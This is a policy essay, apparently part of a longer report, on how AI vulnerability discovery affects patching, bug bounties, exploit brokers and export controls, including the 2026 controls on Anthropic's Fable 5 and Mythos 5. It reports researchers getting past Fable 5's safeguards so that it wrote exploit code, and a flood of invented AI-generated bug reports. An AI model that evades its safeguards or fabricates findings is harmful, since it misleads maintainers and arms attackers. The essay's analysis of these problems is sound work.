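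AI could also write the patches. In a government-run competition in the United States, an AI system found 77% and patched 61% of the flaws organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. Real flaws have proved harder to patch. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models from mid-2026 to fix six serious, complex flaws. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause in place, which is worse than having no patch if people then stop worrying about the flaw. Six difficult cases can't give a general failure rate, but they suggest that a maintainer still has to read each patch carefully, which is the work volunteers have least time for.

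### The people who never get them

Some devices will never get a fix because their makers have stopped supporting them, so *t* is infinite and the only real solution is to replace the device. If attackers find a given flaw at a rate of 0.5 a year, there is a 61% chance that they won't find it within a year. At a rate of 5 a year, the chance is less than 1%. Old routers and firewalls are the worst case because they connect directly to the internet. Edge and security devices accounted for 14% of the flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026, and CISA has issued a separate order on edge devices that no longer get support.

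Companies that patch slowly are in a similar position for months at a time. The security firm Detectify scanned 1,293 companies and found that 86% to 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). This exaggerates the typical delay, because flaws fixed within days soon drop off the list, but it does show that companies leave many serious flaws open for a long time.

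Moody's analysts expect smaller companies to become more attractive targets as AI lowers the cost of an attack. A break-in that took a skilled person a week was worth the effort only against a rich victim. If an agent can do it for a few hundred dollars, a dental practice with an unpatched server may be worth attacking too.

Slow patching could weaken demand for cheaper zero-days, because criminals with so many unpatched targets have less reason to buy a secret flaw. It would make little difference to an intelligence service that has to get into an up-to-date phone.

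### Can anyone clear the old flaws?

In the long run, defenders want to remove flaws faster than programmers create them. Once the number of flaws in a program stabilises, it equals the number of new flaws per year multiplied by the average number of years a flaw survives. A program with 100 new flaws a year and an average survival of five years contains 500 flaws. If AI cuts survival to six months, the number falls to 50. If programmers also use AI to write five times as much code of the same quality, the number rises to 250, still half the original 500.

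The result is much worse if maintainers can't keep up. If 100 new flaws arrive each year and maintainers can fix only 80, the total grows by 20 a year no matter how many the models find. Finding them faster would only lengthen the list of known, unfixed flaws.

The 2025 safety report warns that AI coding assistants can introduce flaws into widely used programs. Reported flaws in software for running AI systems are also increasing. Google counted 2,076 between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026, and VulnCheck found that attackers had started exploiting 28 flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. These totals don't show whether code written by AI has more flaws per line than code written by people. They may partly reflect how many people are searching AI products for flaws, since the products are new and popular.

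Software makers can also use AI to check new code before release. This is probably defenders' best long-term advantage, because attackers can't exploit flaws that never ship. Makers could also have AI rewrite old programs in ways that rule out whole classes of flaw, as the 2026 safety report mentions. A rewrite would remove many memory errors at once, though it could add new logic flaws.

Mozilla's 423 security fixes in a single month show that a well-staffed maker can clear old flaws quickly, but it is still unknown whether the supply is running out. A fair test would run the same model with the same budget on each new version of a program, then count the flaws in old code separately from those in code added since the last version. If the count for old code fell and the count for new code stayed low, the maker would be fixing flaws faster than it added them. In the Windows experiment, the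 researchers checked the later version only for flaws they had already found, so nobody knows how many new ones it added.

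## Would larger bug bounties keep exploits off the market?

Larger bounties could help defenders in two ways. They give people who find flaws more reason to report them instead of selling them to brokers. Once the software's maker fixes a reported flaw, other exploits that rely on it also lose most of their value, including those held by spies and criminals the maker doesn't know about. The first effect depends on how bounties compare with brokers' prices, and the second on how often more than one party knows about the same flaw. AI affects both, and it also lets people submit reports faster than anyone can read them.

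### Buying everything

Dan Geer proposed the boldest version of this idea in a 2014 speech. He wanted the US government to buy every vulnerability on the market and publish them all. The offer would be "Show us a competing bid, and we'll give you 10x" (Geer, 2014, reproduced in the mailing-list post *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*). He expected the high price to attract more people to the search, and he expected publication to wipe out rival countries' stockpiles. Some sellers would refuse to deal with Americans, but he thought they couldn't hold out for long, because someone else would find the same flaws and sell them.

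The plan works only if flaws are fairly scarce. Geer took this condition from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the whole debate about keeping or fixing flaws depends on whether they are. Geer believed flaws were scarce enough, but added that software written by machines might change his analysis.

The plan also depends on different people often finding the same flaws. Suppose a rival agency holds 50 flaws in a program, and the US government buys 50 at $1 million each, ten times a broker's bid of $100,000. If both sets are drawn at random from the same 1,000 flaws, the purchase destroys 2.5 of the rival's flaws on average, at a cost of $20 million each. If both are drawn from the same 100 easy-to-find flaws, it destroys 25 on average, at $2 million each.

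Under Geer's plan, buying an easy flaw that AI models keep finding would make many rival copies useless, but there is little reason to pay ten times the market price for something the software's maker could find with the same model. Buying a rare flaw would make few copies useless, and the supply of rare flaws might not run out. The government would also have to check that every competing bid was real and that nobody had planted a flaw to sell it.

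### What bounties pay

Software makers already spend a lot on bounties. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers that year, a record and over 40% more than in 2024. The average was roughly $24,000 per researcher. At Crowdfense's top rate, the $17 million would have bought only two iPhone exploit chains.

The largest rewards are for full exploit chains. In spring 2026, Google set maximum rewards of up to $1.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million in October 2025 for chains comparable to those used in spyware attacks, and said bonuses could take the total above $5 million.

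| Target | Maker's top reward | Crowdfense's top offer |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, full chain | $250,000, or about $500,000 with a bonus | $3 million |
| Android, zero-click chain | $1.5 million (Google Pixel) | $5 million |
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $2 million, or over $5 million with bonuses | $7 million |

Google's $1.5 million reward is for breaking into the Pixel's separate security chip and keeping that access, which many spying jobs don't require. Without lasting access, the reward is $750,000. Brokers tend to pay only 30 to 70% of their advertised maximums. That would still be $900,000 to $2.1 million for a Chrome chain, far more than Google pays. For an iPhone chain it would be $2.1 million to $4.9 million, so Apple's basic reward is close to the bottom of the range.

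A smaller bounty can be the better deal because a broker wants a more finished product. Suppose a researcher can report an exploit chain to Google for $250,000 today or spend six months making it reliable enough for a broker who will pay $1 million. If secret flaws last 6.9 years on average, the chain has a 93% chance of surviving those six months, and the broker's offer is worth about $930,000. If they last three months on average, the chance is 14% and the offer is worth about $135,000. Google's reward becomes the better choice once the average falls below about four months, even before counting the extra work. AI could therefore make existing bounties more competitive by shortening the time flaws stay secret.

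Google paid XBOW $250,000 for a Chrome exploit chain (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). After about $40,000 in AI charges, XBOW had about $210,000 left to cover its staff's time. A broker might have paid several times as much for a more reliable version, but a secret sale would have brought XBOW no publicity.

In spring 2026, Google cut some Android and Chrome rewards for single flaws, acknowledging that this "may reduce the payout for a single bug report", as quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. It also gave priority to flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. In October it raised many Chrome rewards, which Kovacs (2026) describes in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* as a partial reversal.

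*Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google raised its basic reward for a memory error from $500 to $2,000. It now pays up to $20,000 for an error that lets an attacker write data of their choice into one of Chrome's more powerful processes. The old basic reward was about the lowest estimate of what it cost to find and check a Firefox vulnerability with Claude Opus 4.6, so many more searches would make a profit at $2,000.

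### A fixed price and a growing supply

If a programme pays a fixed price per flaw, anyone who can find new flaws for less than that price has a reason to keep looking. When people did all the searching, their limited time held down the total a programme paid, but an AI user can run a thousand agents at once.

Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announces 327 security fixes in one version of Chrome. Google found many of the flaws itself. It reported six of the first seven critical flaws on the list, all within five days in May, and paid an outside researcher $25,000 for the seventh. If outsiders had reported all 327 flaws and Google had paid $2,000 for each, the bounties would have totaled $654,000. At $20,000 each, they would have totaled $6.5 million, more than a third of what Google paid in bounties across all its products in 2025.

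Duplicate reports add to reviewers' work without making the software safer. If ten people's agents find the same flaw with a $2,000 bounty, each person's expected reward is $200, but the company has to review ten reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an earlier study of a similar influx, when many new researchers joined a bounty platform during the COVID-19 pandemic. Valid duplicates rose disproportionately, which lowered the expected reward for good work.

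False reports are a bigger problem because they take almost no effort to produce. Google's open-source bounty, which paid $100 to $31,337 per report, was already receiving a surge of them in March 2026. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) says that some gave invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, while others described real mistakes in code that no attacker could reach. Google demanded stronger proof and stopped paying for some minor flaws. On 1 October it stopped taking reports of flaws in its open-source products, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain and expects to give an update in early 2027.

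Oyama and colleagues collect many similar changes. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, the code-hosting company, has since also split its bounty into public and private schemes.

| Programme or platform | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | New researchers may send one report a day until one earns a reward | October 2025 |
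| curl | Ended its bounty | January 2026 |
| Node.js, on HackerOne | Blocks new researchers who have no track record | February 2026 |
| Bugcrowd | Permanent bans for mass-submitting low-effort reports | March 2026 |
| GitHub | Requires a working demonstration | May 2026 |
| Google open source | Stopped taking reports of product flaws | October 2026 |

Bugcrowd acted after the number of reports in its queue more than quadrupled in three weeks. Bugcrowd and HackerOne both run bounties for other organisations, while the Node.js rule applies only to the Node.js project.

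A project may still receive vulnerability reports after it stops paying for them. Ten months after curl closed its bounty, Daniel Stenberg was still working through reports from Anthropic. But he had acknowledged in 2025 that even lowering the reward would deter some highly skilled researchers.

Private bounty programs avoid most spam by limiting who can take part. Google's four invitation-only events in 2025 produced about 384 reports and paid $2.9 million in rewards, or roughly $7,700 per report. However, talented newcomers may not be invited, and a broker might buy their exploits instead.

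### Do stricter rules help software makers?

Oyama and colleagues built an economic model to test whether entry rules benefit the companies they are supposed to protect. It extends an earlier model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which skilled researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Their chance of finding a flaw first depends on how hard they search compared with everyone else. A researcher who finds it first gets the bounty and some reputation, but if an attacker does, the software maker pays for the damage.

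The new model adds two costs. Taking part costs each researcher something, such as the time needed to write a working demonstration, and researchers join only as long as their expected gain covers it. Attackers don't use the platform, so the rules cost them nothing. The maker also has to process reports, and the model assumes that the number of reports rises in proportion to how hard the researchers search:

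Maker's cost = *K* × (*A* × damage + *B* × bounty) + *β* × *E*

*K* is the chance that the software still has a severe flaw at release. *A* is the chance that an attacker finds it first, and *B* is the chance that a researcher does. *E* is the researchers' total effort, and *β* is the cost of processing the reports that one unit of effort produces.

Stricter rules drive some researchers away, so attackers win more often and damage rises, but spending on bounties and report processing falls. In the main example, which has ten attackers, raising the cost of taking part by 36% cuts the number of researchers from about 26 to 9.

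| Processing burden (*β*) | Maker's cost, lenient rules | Maker's cost, strict rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

When the damage per flaw is 30, strict rules become worthwhile once *β* is above about 0.21. When the damage rises to 100, the break-even point rises to about 0.85, so companies with more to lose from a break-in need a much heavier processing burden before strict rules make sense. This trend is more useful than the exact values, because the units are artificial and a company can't look up its own position in the table.

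A larger bounty only partly offsets the harm from stricter rules. With *β* at 0.2, a maker that always sets the best possible bounty raises it from 17.3 to 19.7 when the rules tighten. It still loses 58% of its researchers, and its total cost rises slightly. In the main example, such a maker never gains from strict rules, because it could already have reduced the number of reports by paying less.

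The harm can also be hard to see. When the maker leaves its bounty unchanged, each remaining researcher has fewer rivals, so their chance of being the first to find a given flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. A platform that tracks success per researcher would conclude that its rules were working.

Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out junk reports, which is a serious omission. The rules are mainly meant to keep those reports out, so the model probably makes the rules look worse than they are. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws, which is questionable given RAND's low collision rates. In the main example, attackers win most of the races, and giving them a more realistic share lowers the break-even point to between 0.03 and 0.20. The model is a good reason to worry about losing skilled researchers, but it doesn't show that the new rules have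 backfired.

One of its results does give companies a practical test, though. A rule has certainly helped if it saves more money than the drop in valid, severe reports multiplied by the average damage from a missed flaw. For example, if a company saves $200,000 and receives ten fewer such reports, the rule was worthwhile as long as a missed flaw costs less than $20,000 on average. If a missed flaw costs more, the test is inconclusive, because attackers won't find every flaw that researchers fail to report.

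Older evidence also suggests that larger rewards attract few extra reports. Sridhar and Ng, as cited by Oyama and colleagues, analysed over 3,800 months of data from individual HackerOne programmes and concluded that researchers were motivated mainly by things other than money. Their data end in 2020. People who run large numbers of AI agents will probably care more about the price, because they have a computing bill to cover.

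### Pricing an AI agent's work in bounties

In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues tested how much AI agents could have earned from real bounties. They rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws that had earned researchers bounties of $10 to $30,485 each. In one system, Lunary, a user could delete another user's project because the software didn't check who owned it. The fix added one condition to a database command.

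The agents faced three tasks for each flaw, with up to three attempts at each task. For "Detect", the agent got the code without any hints and had to write an exploit that worked on the current version but failed on a patched one, or that visibly broke the system. For "Exploit", it also got a description of the flaw. For "Patch", it had to stop a known exploit without breaking the software's other functions.

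| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI | 5% ($2,400) | 32.5% | 90% ($14,422) |
| Claude Code | 5% ($1,350) | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% ($1,025) | 67.5% | 45–60% (range for all custom agents) |

A 5% score means the agent found flaws in only two of the 40 tasks. Codex CLI completed 36 patches, worth about $400 each. These results are from 2025 tests of models such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the detection scores are weak evidence of what agents can find now. The patch scores may be too high, since a patch can stop one exploit and leave other routes to the flaw open.

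The dollar figures are what people earned for the same work before agents could do it. If agents could find most of these flaws for a few dollars each, bounty programmes probably wouldn't keep paying the old prices, so an agent's score in bounty dollars is a poor forecast of its owner's income.

### Better ways to spend the money

Google now suggests that people who used to report flaws in its open-source products try its Patch Rewards Program instead. Google's revised bounties also pay more for reports that include a suggested patch, according to CyberMaterial. Pesoli and colleagues think a report should come with a patch, a test, and an explanation of what the change might break. A programme could also pay only after a maintainer accepts the fix, so that senders get nothing for bad work. But someone still has to review each patch, and the reward goes to the sender. Sharing it with the maintainer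 would be fairer, but it would also give maintainers a reason to approve weak fixes.

Cantina, a platform for cryptocurrency bounties, requires researchers to put down a deposit with each report. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam or low-effort AI output and refunds it if the researcher made an honest mistake. If the reward is $2,000, a junk report with a 1% chance of being accepted is worth $20 on average, so a $25 deposit makes sending it unprofitable. A careful researcher's report with a 50% chance is worth $1,000 on average, so the deposit hardly matters.

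Deposits work less well for the largest rewards. A 1% chance of $250,000 is worth $2,500, so a deposit would have to be slightly more than that to deter long-shot reports, and many honest researchers couldn't risk it. Reviewers also make mistakes. They closed the security company GitGuardian's reports of leaked private keys without payment because they wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. Still, deposits look better than shutting out all newcomers, because they mostly penalise bad reports.

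**Lower prices for common flaws.** A programme doesn't need to know in advance which flaws are common. In 2004 Ozment, in *Bug Auctions*, proposed a reward that rises until someone reports a flaw and then drops back to its starting level:

Reward = (*R*₀ + *r* × *t*) × severity

*R*₀ is the starting reward, *t* is the time since the last report and *r* is how fast the reward rises. If many people can find a flaw, one of them will probably report it early, before someone else does. A flaw that only one person can find will earn a higher reward.

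This also limits the bill. If all flaws have the same severity, the total paid in a year is *R*₀ for each report plus *r* for each day. If the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1,000 a day, a thousand valid reports in a year would cost about $465,000, compared with $2 million at a flat $2,000 each. Ten thousand would cost about $1.4 million instead of $20 million.

But the auction also gives finders a reason to wait for a better price before reporting a flaw. Ozment meant it for testing software before release, when a delay doesn't endanger users. If the software is already in use, an attacker could find the flaw while the finder waits.

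Large rewards for full exploit chains attract fewer junk reports because a full chain is hard to fake, and full chains are also what brokers want most. Google has extended the idea to its cloud business with a new top award for research that demonstrates full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). But a chain premium can encourage researchers to delay reporting two flaws while they look for a third. A programme could reduce the delay by paying for each flaw immediately and adding a bonus if the same researcher later completes the chain.

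**Funding maintainers.** Bug bounties don't help volunteer maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on open-source software to pay for searching it for bugs, checking the findings and preparing patches before they contact a maintainer. They would judge success by the number of accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time. Paying maintainers directly would also help. The $17 million that Google spent on bounties in 2025 would employ 68 full-time engineers for a year at $250,000 each. Because many projects now take longer to fix bugs than to find them, funding maintainers would probably make users safer than another large increase in bounties would.

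A software maker can run the models on its own code, paying for computing time instead of a reward for every flaw. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using its Gemini model to find, sort and patch flaws in Chrome. Another Google agent, PageBreak, has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in the company's web applications, according to Keverenge. The maker can then focus its bounties on flaws its own searches miss. If outsiders keep earning rewards with cheap public models, the maker isn't searching hard enough.

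Small software makers may not be able to afford this, and even Google can struggle with the results. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, says Google is "completely overwhelmed" by flaws that AI models have found inside and outside the company, and that the volume is affecting how Google handles Android security fixes.

### Which sellers could bounties win over?

Bounties are most likely to attract people who hold an ordinary flaw or one part of an exploit chain. Most brokers don't want an unfinished product, and the finder may have no contacts in government. Reporting the flaw is legal, and the finder can usually take public credit for it. As AI makes such flaws more common, a modest reward paid quickly may be enough to persuade finders to report them.

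Researchers who can build complete exploit chains are harder to win over. Some will accept less money to stay out of the spyware business or to publish their work. Others will sell to the highest bidder, and Apple's top reward, with bonuses, is the only one in the comparison that comes near a broker's maximum. Raising the other rewards would make the most sense for phones and browsers, where one fix can protect hundreds of millions of people and few researchers can claim the reward.

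Larger bounties would do little to attract government hackers or contractors' employees, who usually aren't free to report what they find at work. They also wouldn't attract a thief whose agent can take millions directly from a smart contract, or someone like Peter Williams, whose exploits belonged to his employer. Identity checks shut out researchers in some countries, whatever the reward. A bounty can still hurt all of these people by paying someone else to report the same flaw, but others are least likely to find the rare flaws that spies value most.

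## Would export controls and sanctions work?

Governments can try to keep exploits from dangerous buyers by requiring a licence to sell them abroad, or by punishing anyone who deals with particular brokers. These measures have hurt individual companies, but there is no good evidence that they have shrunk the exploit trade. The main US licensing rule doesn't cover an exploit sold on its own, and a buyer who can produce exploits at home with an AI model doesn't need to import them.

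### The 2013 controls and the backlash

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use products (with both civilian and military uses) should need an export licence. Each country writes the list into its own law. In 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", which roughly means software designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and then to take or change data or make a program run someone else's instructions. Many zero-day exploits fit that description.

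According to the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Information Security Controls* (2021), the 2013 Wassenaar controls covered the systems that deliver and command intrusion software, the technology for making and using those systems, and the technology for developing intrusion software. They did not cover intrusion software itself. People involved in the negotiations told the law website Just Security that they were targeting commercial surveillance systems, not exploits. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* names Hacking Team and the German spyware company FinFisher as the kind of business they had in mind.

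The word "technology" caused the trouble because in export law it includes information, so an email explaining how an exploit works could count. In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed a US version of the controls, under which it would normally have refused licences for products with zero-day capabilities. The proposal received almost 300 comments. Security companies and researchers objected that the wording covered far more than spyware, that ordinary work would need licences, and that the control on development technology could cripple research. Published research was exempt, but people who find a flaw usually discuss it privately until there is a patch.

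In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary told objectors that the United States had asked the other members to drop the control on development technology, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana. All 41 members had to agree. They kept the control, but in December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack. They also narrowed the wording on delivery systems and excluded tools that only provide basic software updates.

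Virus Bulletin welcomed the exemptions in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), because it had feared that the old text could seriously hinder disclosure. SecurityWeek reports that others in the industry still found the wording too broad. Ruohonen and Kimppa (*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, 2019) point out that controls on intrusion software implicitly involve vulnerabilities and exploits, which export rules hadn't covered before. This helps explain why the negotiators and the researchers read the same text differently.

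### Does the US rule cover a bare exploit?

The US rule took effect in March 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) state explicitly that the rule doesn't control exploits, even secret ones that are ready to run.

| What the seller sends abroad | Does the rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| An unpublished exploit on its own | No |
| Software specially designed to deliver or command exploits | Yes |
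| Unpublished know-how for developing exploits | Yes, unless it is shared to get a flaw fixed or respond to an attack |
| Anything already published | No |
| Hacking as a service | No, unless controlled items go with it |

The rule doesn't cover exploits, even those that also deliver other intrusion software. A seller whose exploit chain includes its own delivery code may therefore face fewer restrictions than one who sells a separate delivery system. The main exception is an exploit made for military attacks, which may fall under the stricter US arms-export rules.

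According to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, exporters need a licence to send a covered item anywhere but Canada, unless an exception applies. The Commerce Department created a broad exception for most customers in most countries. The exception generally excludes government customers in a long list of countries, including China, and many private customers in the countries of greatest concern. It never applies if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to break into a system without its owner's permission.

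Suppose a US company sells a private broker in Dubai an exploit chain, a delivery system and a manual on building similar exploits. The chain needs no licence under this rule, but the delivery system and the manual do if the company has reason to know that the broker's customers will use them to break into people's phones, as they presumably will. The licence requirement therefore applies to the parts that a well-staffed spy agency could most easily build itself.

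The Commerce Department expected the rule to affect few sales. It counted 120 shipments from 2020, worth $1.9 million in total, that would now need a licence in existing product categories. It put the cost of compliance at $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody offered another figure (Federal Register, 2022). These estimates of paperwork don't show whether the rule has stopped a dangerous sale.

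### What happened to the spyware companies

The best evidence that export controls can hurt a seller comes from two companies SecurityWeek names, Hacking Team and FinFisher. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general licence that had let Hacking Team sell outside the European Union, so the company needed approval for each sale. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022, during a criminal investigation into whether it had sold spyware to Turkey without a licence, and German prosecutors charged four former executives the next year. But in both cases leaks or outside investigators had already exposed the company's customers, and a licensing office can do little about sales it doesn't know about.

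The United States has also tried to reduce demand for spyware and restrict the companies that make it. In November 2021 it put NSO Group on a trade blacklist that restricts sales of American technology to the company. In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a security risk to the United States or that foreign governments were likely to misuse. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies behind Intellexa, which sells the Predator spyware.

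NSO already had money problems and struggled to pay its debts after the blacklisting, but it stayed in business. Surveillance vendors and their customers were still the biggest known users of zero-days in 2025. They might have used more without the US measures, but the industry can clearly still get exploits.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to agree on responsible use of commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for governments, but there is no public evidence that a government has cancelled a purchase because of it. Since governments are the industry's main customers, they could make the code more convincing by publishing how many suppliers they have turned away and why.

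### Operation Zero and the contractor

On 24 February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Komersant Ukrainian's *Washington slaps sanctions on Russian hackers* lists a company in the United Arab Emirates among them. Such sanctions freeze any property within US reach and forbid Americans to deal with those named. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* notes that the government also enforced, for the first time, a law against stealing American trade secrets.

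Hackread's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Over Stolen US Cyber Tools* reports that the sanctions followed the sentencing of Peter Williams, the contractor executive who sold Operation Zero eight stolen exploit components. Operation Zero had already resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to the Treasury announcement reproduced in MalwareTips' *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*.

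Prosecuting Williams probably did more to deter others than sanctioning the broker. An employee with a security clearance, a good salary and a home in a country that cooperates with US police has a lot to lose. A Russian broker that sells to the Russian government can manage without American banks. But the sanctions make it much riskier for foreign researchers to sell to the broker, which may still want their exploits.

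Nobody seems to have published evidence of what Operation Zero has bought since the sanctions. It cut its top advertised price sharply about six months before them, so they can't have been the cause. One sign that the sanctions are working might be higher offers to foreign sellers, to make up for the extra risk.

### China's reporting rule

China has done more than any other country to direct newly found flaws to the state. Since September 2021, companies that supply software and network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The rule also bans sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

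This rule seems to have changed behaviour. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to Log4j's developers. The suspension showed other Chinese companies that they could be punished for failing to report flaws to the ministry promptly. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to hackers based in China using more zero-days. That is weaker evidence, because China was expanding its hacking operations anyway and Microsoft couldn't trace particular attacks to particular reports.

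AI could make China's 48-hour reporting rule more valuable to the state. If a company's models find ten times as many flaws, the ministry gets ten times as many reports within 48 hours, while fixes can take months to reach users. *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* (Benincasa, 2026) argues that rules on disclosing vulnerabilities are among the most plausible routes to cyber disarmament. But such rules can also give a government flaws to exploit if it learns about them well before the public does and isn't obliged to help fix them.

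### When nothing crosses the border

Export controls work best on things that are hard to make and easy to inspect at a port. They have always suited exploits poorly, because an exploit is a small file that a seller can email. AI makes them even less suitable, because an agency can run a model on its own computers, find a flaw in a phone and use it without buying anything abroad. A government that wants to interfere then has to control access to the model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the chips that run it.

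| Point of control | US position in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | One order in June, since lifted, then voluntary testing | Open-weight models from other countries |
| Model weights | General control rescinded before enforcement | Anyone can copy weights that are already public |
| Chips | Licences for many foreign data centres | Using a model takes far less computing than training one |

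The general control on weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule requires licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restricts chip exports to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

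Chip controls could slow the training of China's next models, including open-weight ones that criminals would otherwise use. That may be their most useful effect on the exploit market. The controls would do little about models that already exist. An attacker wouldn't need a data centre full of restricted chips to repeat XBOW's $40,000 Chrome project, let alone one of Anyday's $25 crashes.

### Eighteen days of controls on Fable and Mythos

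The US government imposed export controls on an AI model in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which was for the public and had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected defenders. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both off for everyone.

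Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order came after researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit it. When Anthropic repeated the tests, it found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and its findings are consistent with other evidence that many models find the same easy flaws.

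The order also had a weak legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it new to treat a model as a controlled item, or remote access to one as an export. In three earlier opinions, the Commerce Department had said that using software over the internet isn't an export, and it said much the same about running hacking tools from a US server in its 2022 answers on the intrusion-software rule. The department can, however, impose a licence requirement on a company at once, without asking for public comments, by sending it an "is informed" letter, as Lawfare explains. US rules also count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which is why the order affected Anthropic's own staff.

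The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, such as China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this breadth unprecedented. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly avoid the restrictions through the exception for published software. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The head of the export-control office later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

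On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. So the order led Anthropic to improve a safeguard quickly. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the control was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further, arguing that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That claim is too strong, since Anthropic obeyed within hours and the model was out of reach for 18 days. A company that runs its model on its own servers is a chokepoint, but other companies have similar models, and some give theirs away.

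### Government testing and vetted users

By late 2026 the United States relied mainly on voluntary testing. An executive order of 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access to new models but explicitly does not create a licensing system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government can have up to 30 days to vet a model. Secret tests of hacking ability determine which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

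Calling the arrangement "voluntary" may be generous. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, and said this shouldn't become the normal process. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August. The White House still hadn't published it in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Until the framework is published, outsiders can't judge the rules, and a foreign company can't easily tell whether it will keep its access.

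Laboratories also restrict access themselves. Anthropic gives its least restricted models to vetted organisations and filters the public versions using smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. For Fable 5, these filters block clearly harmful requests, such as building an exploit chain, as well as ambiguous ones and many that are probably innocent. Blocked requests go to an older model. Anthropic blocks the probably innocent requests as a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still hasn't reached anything dangerous.

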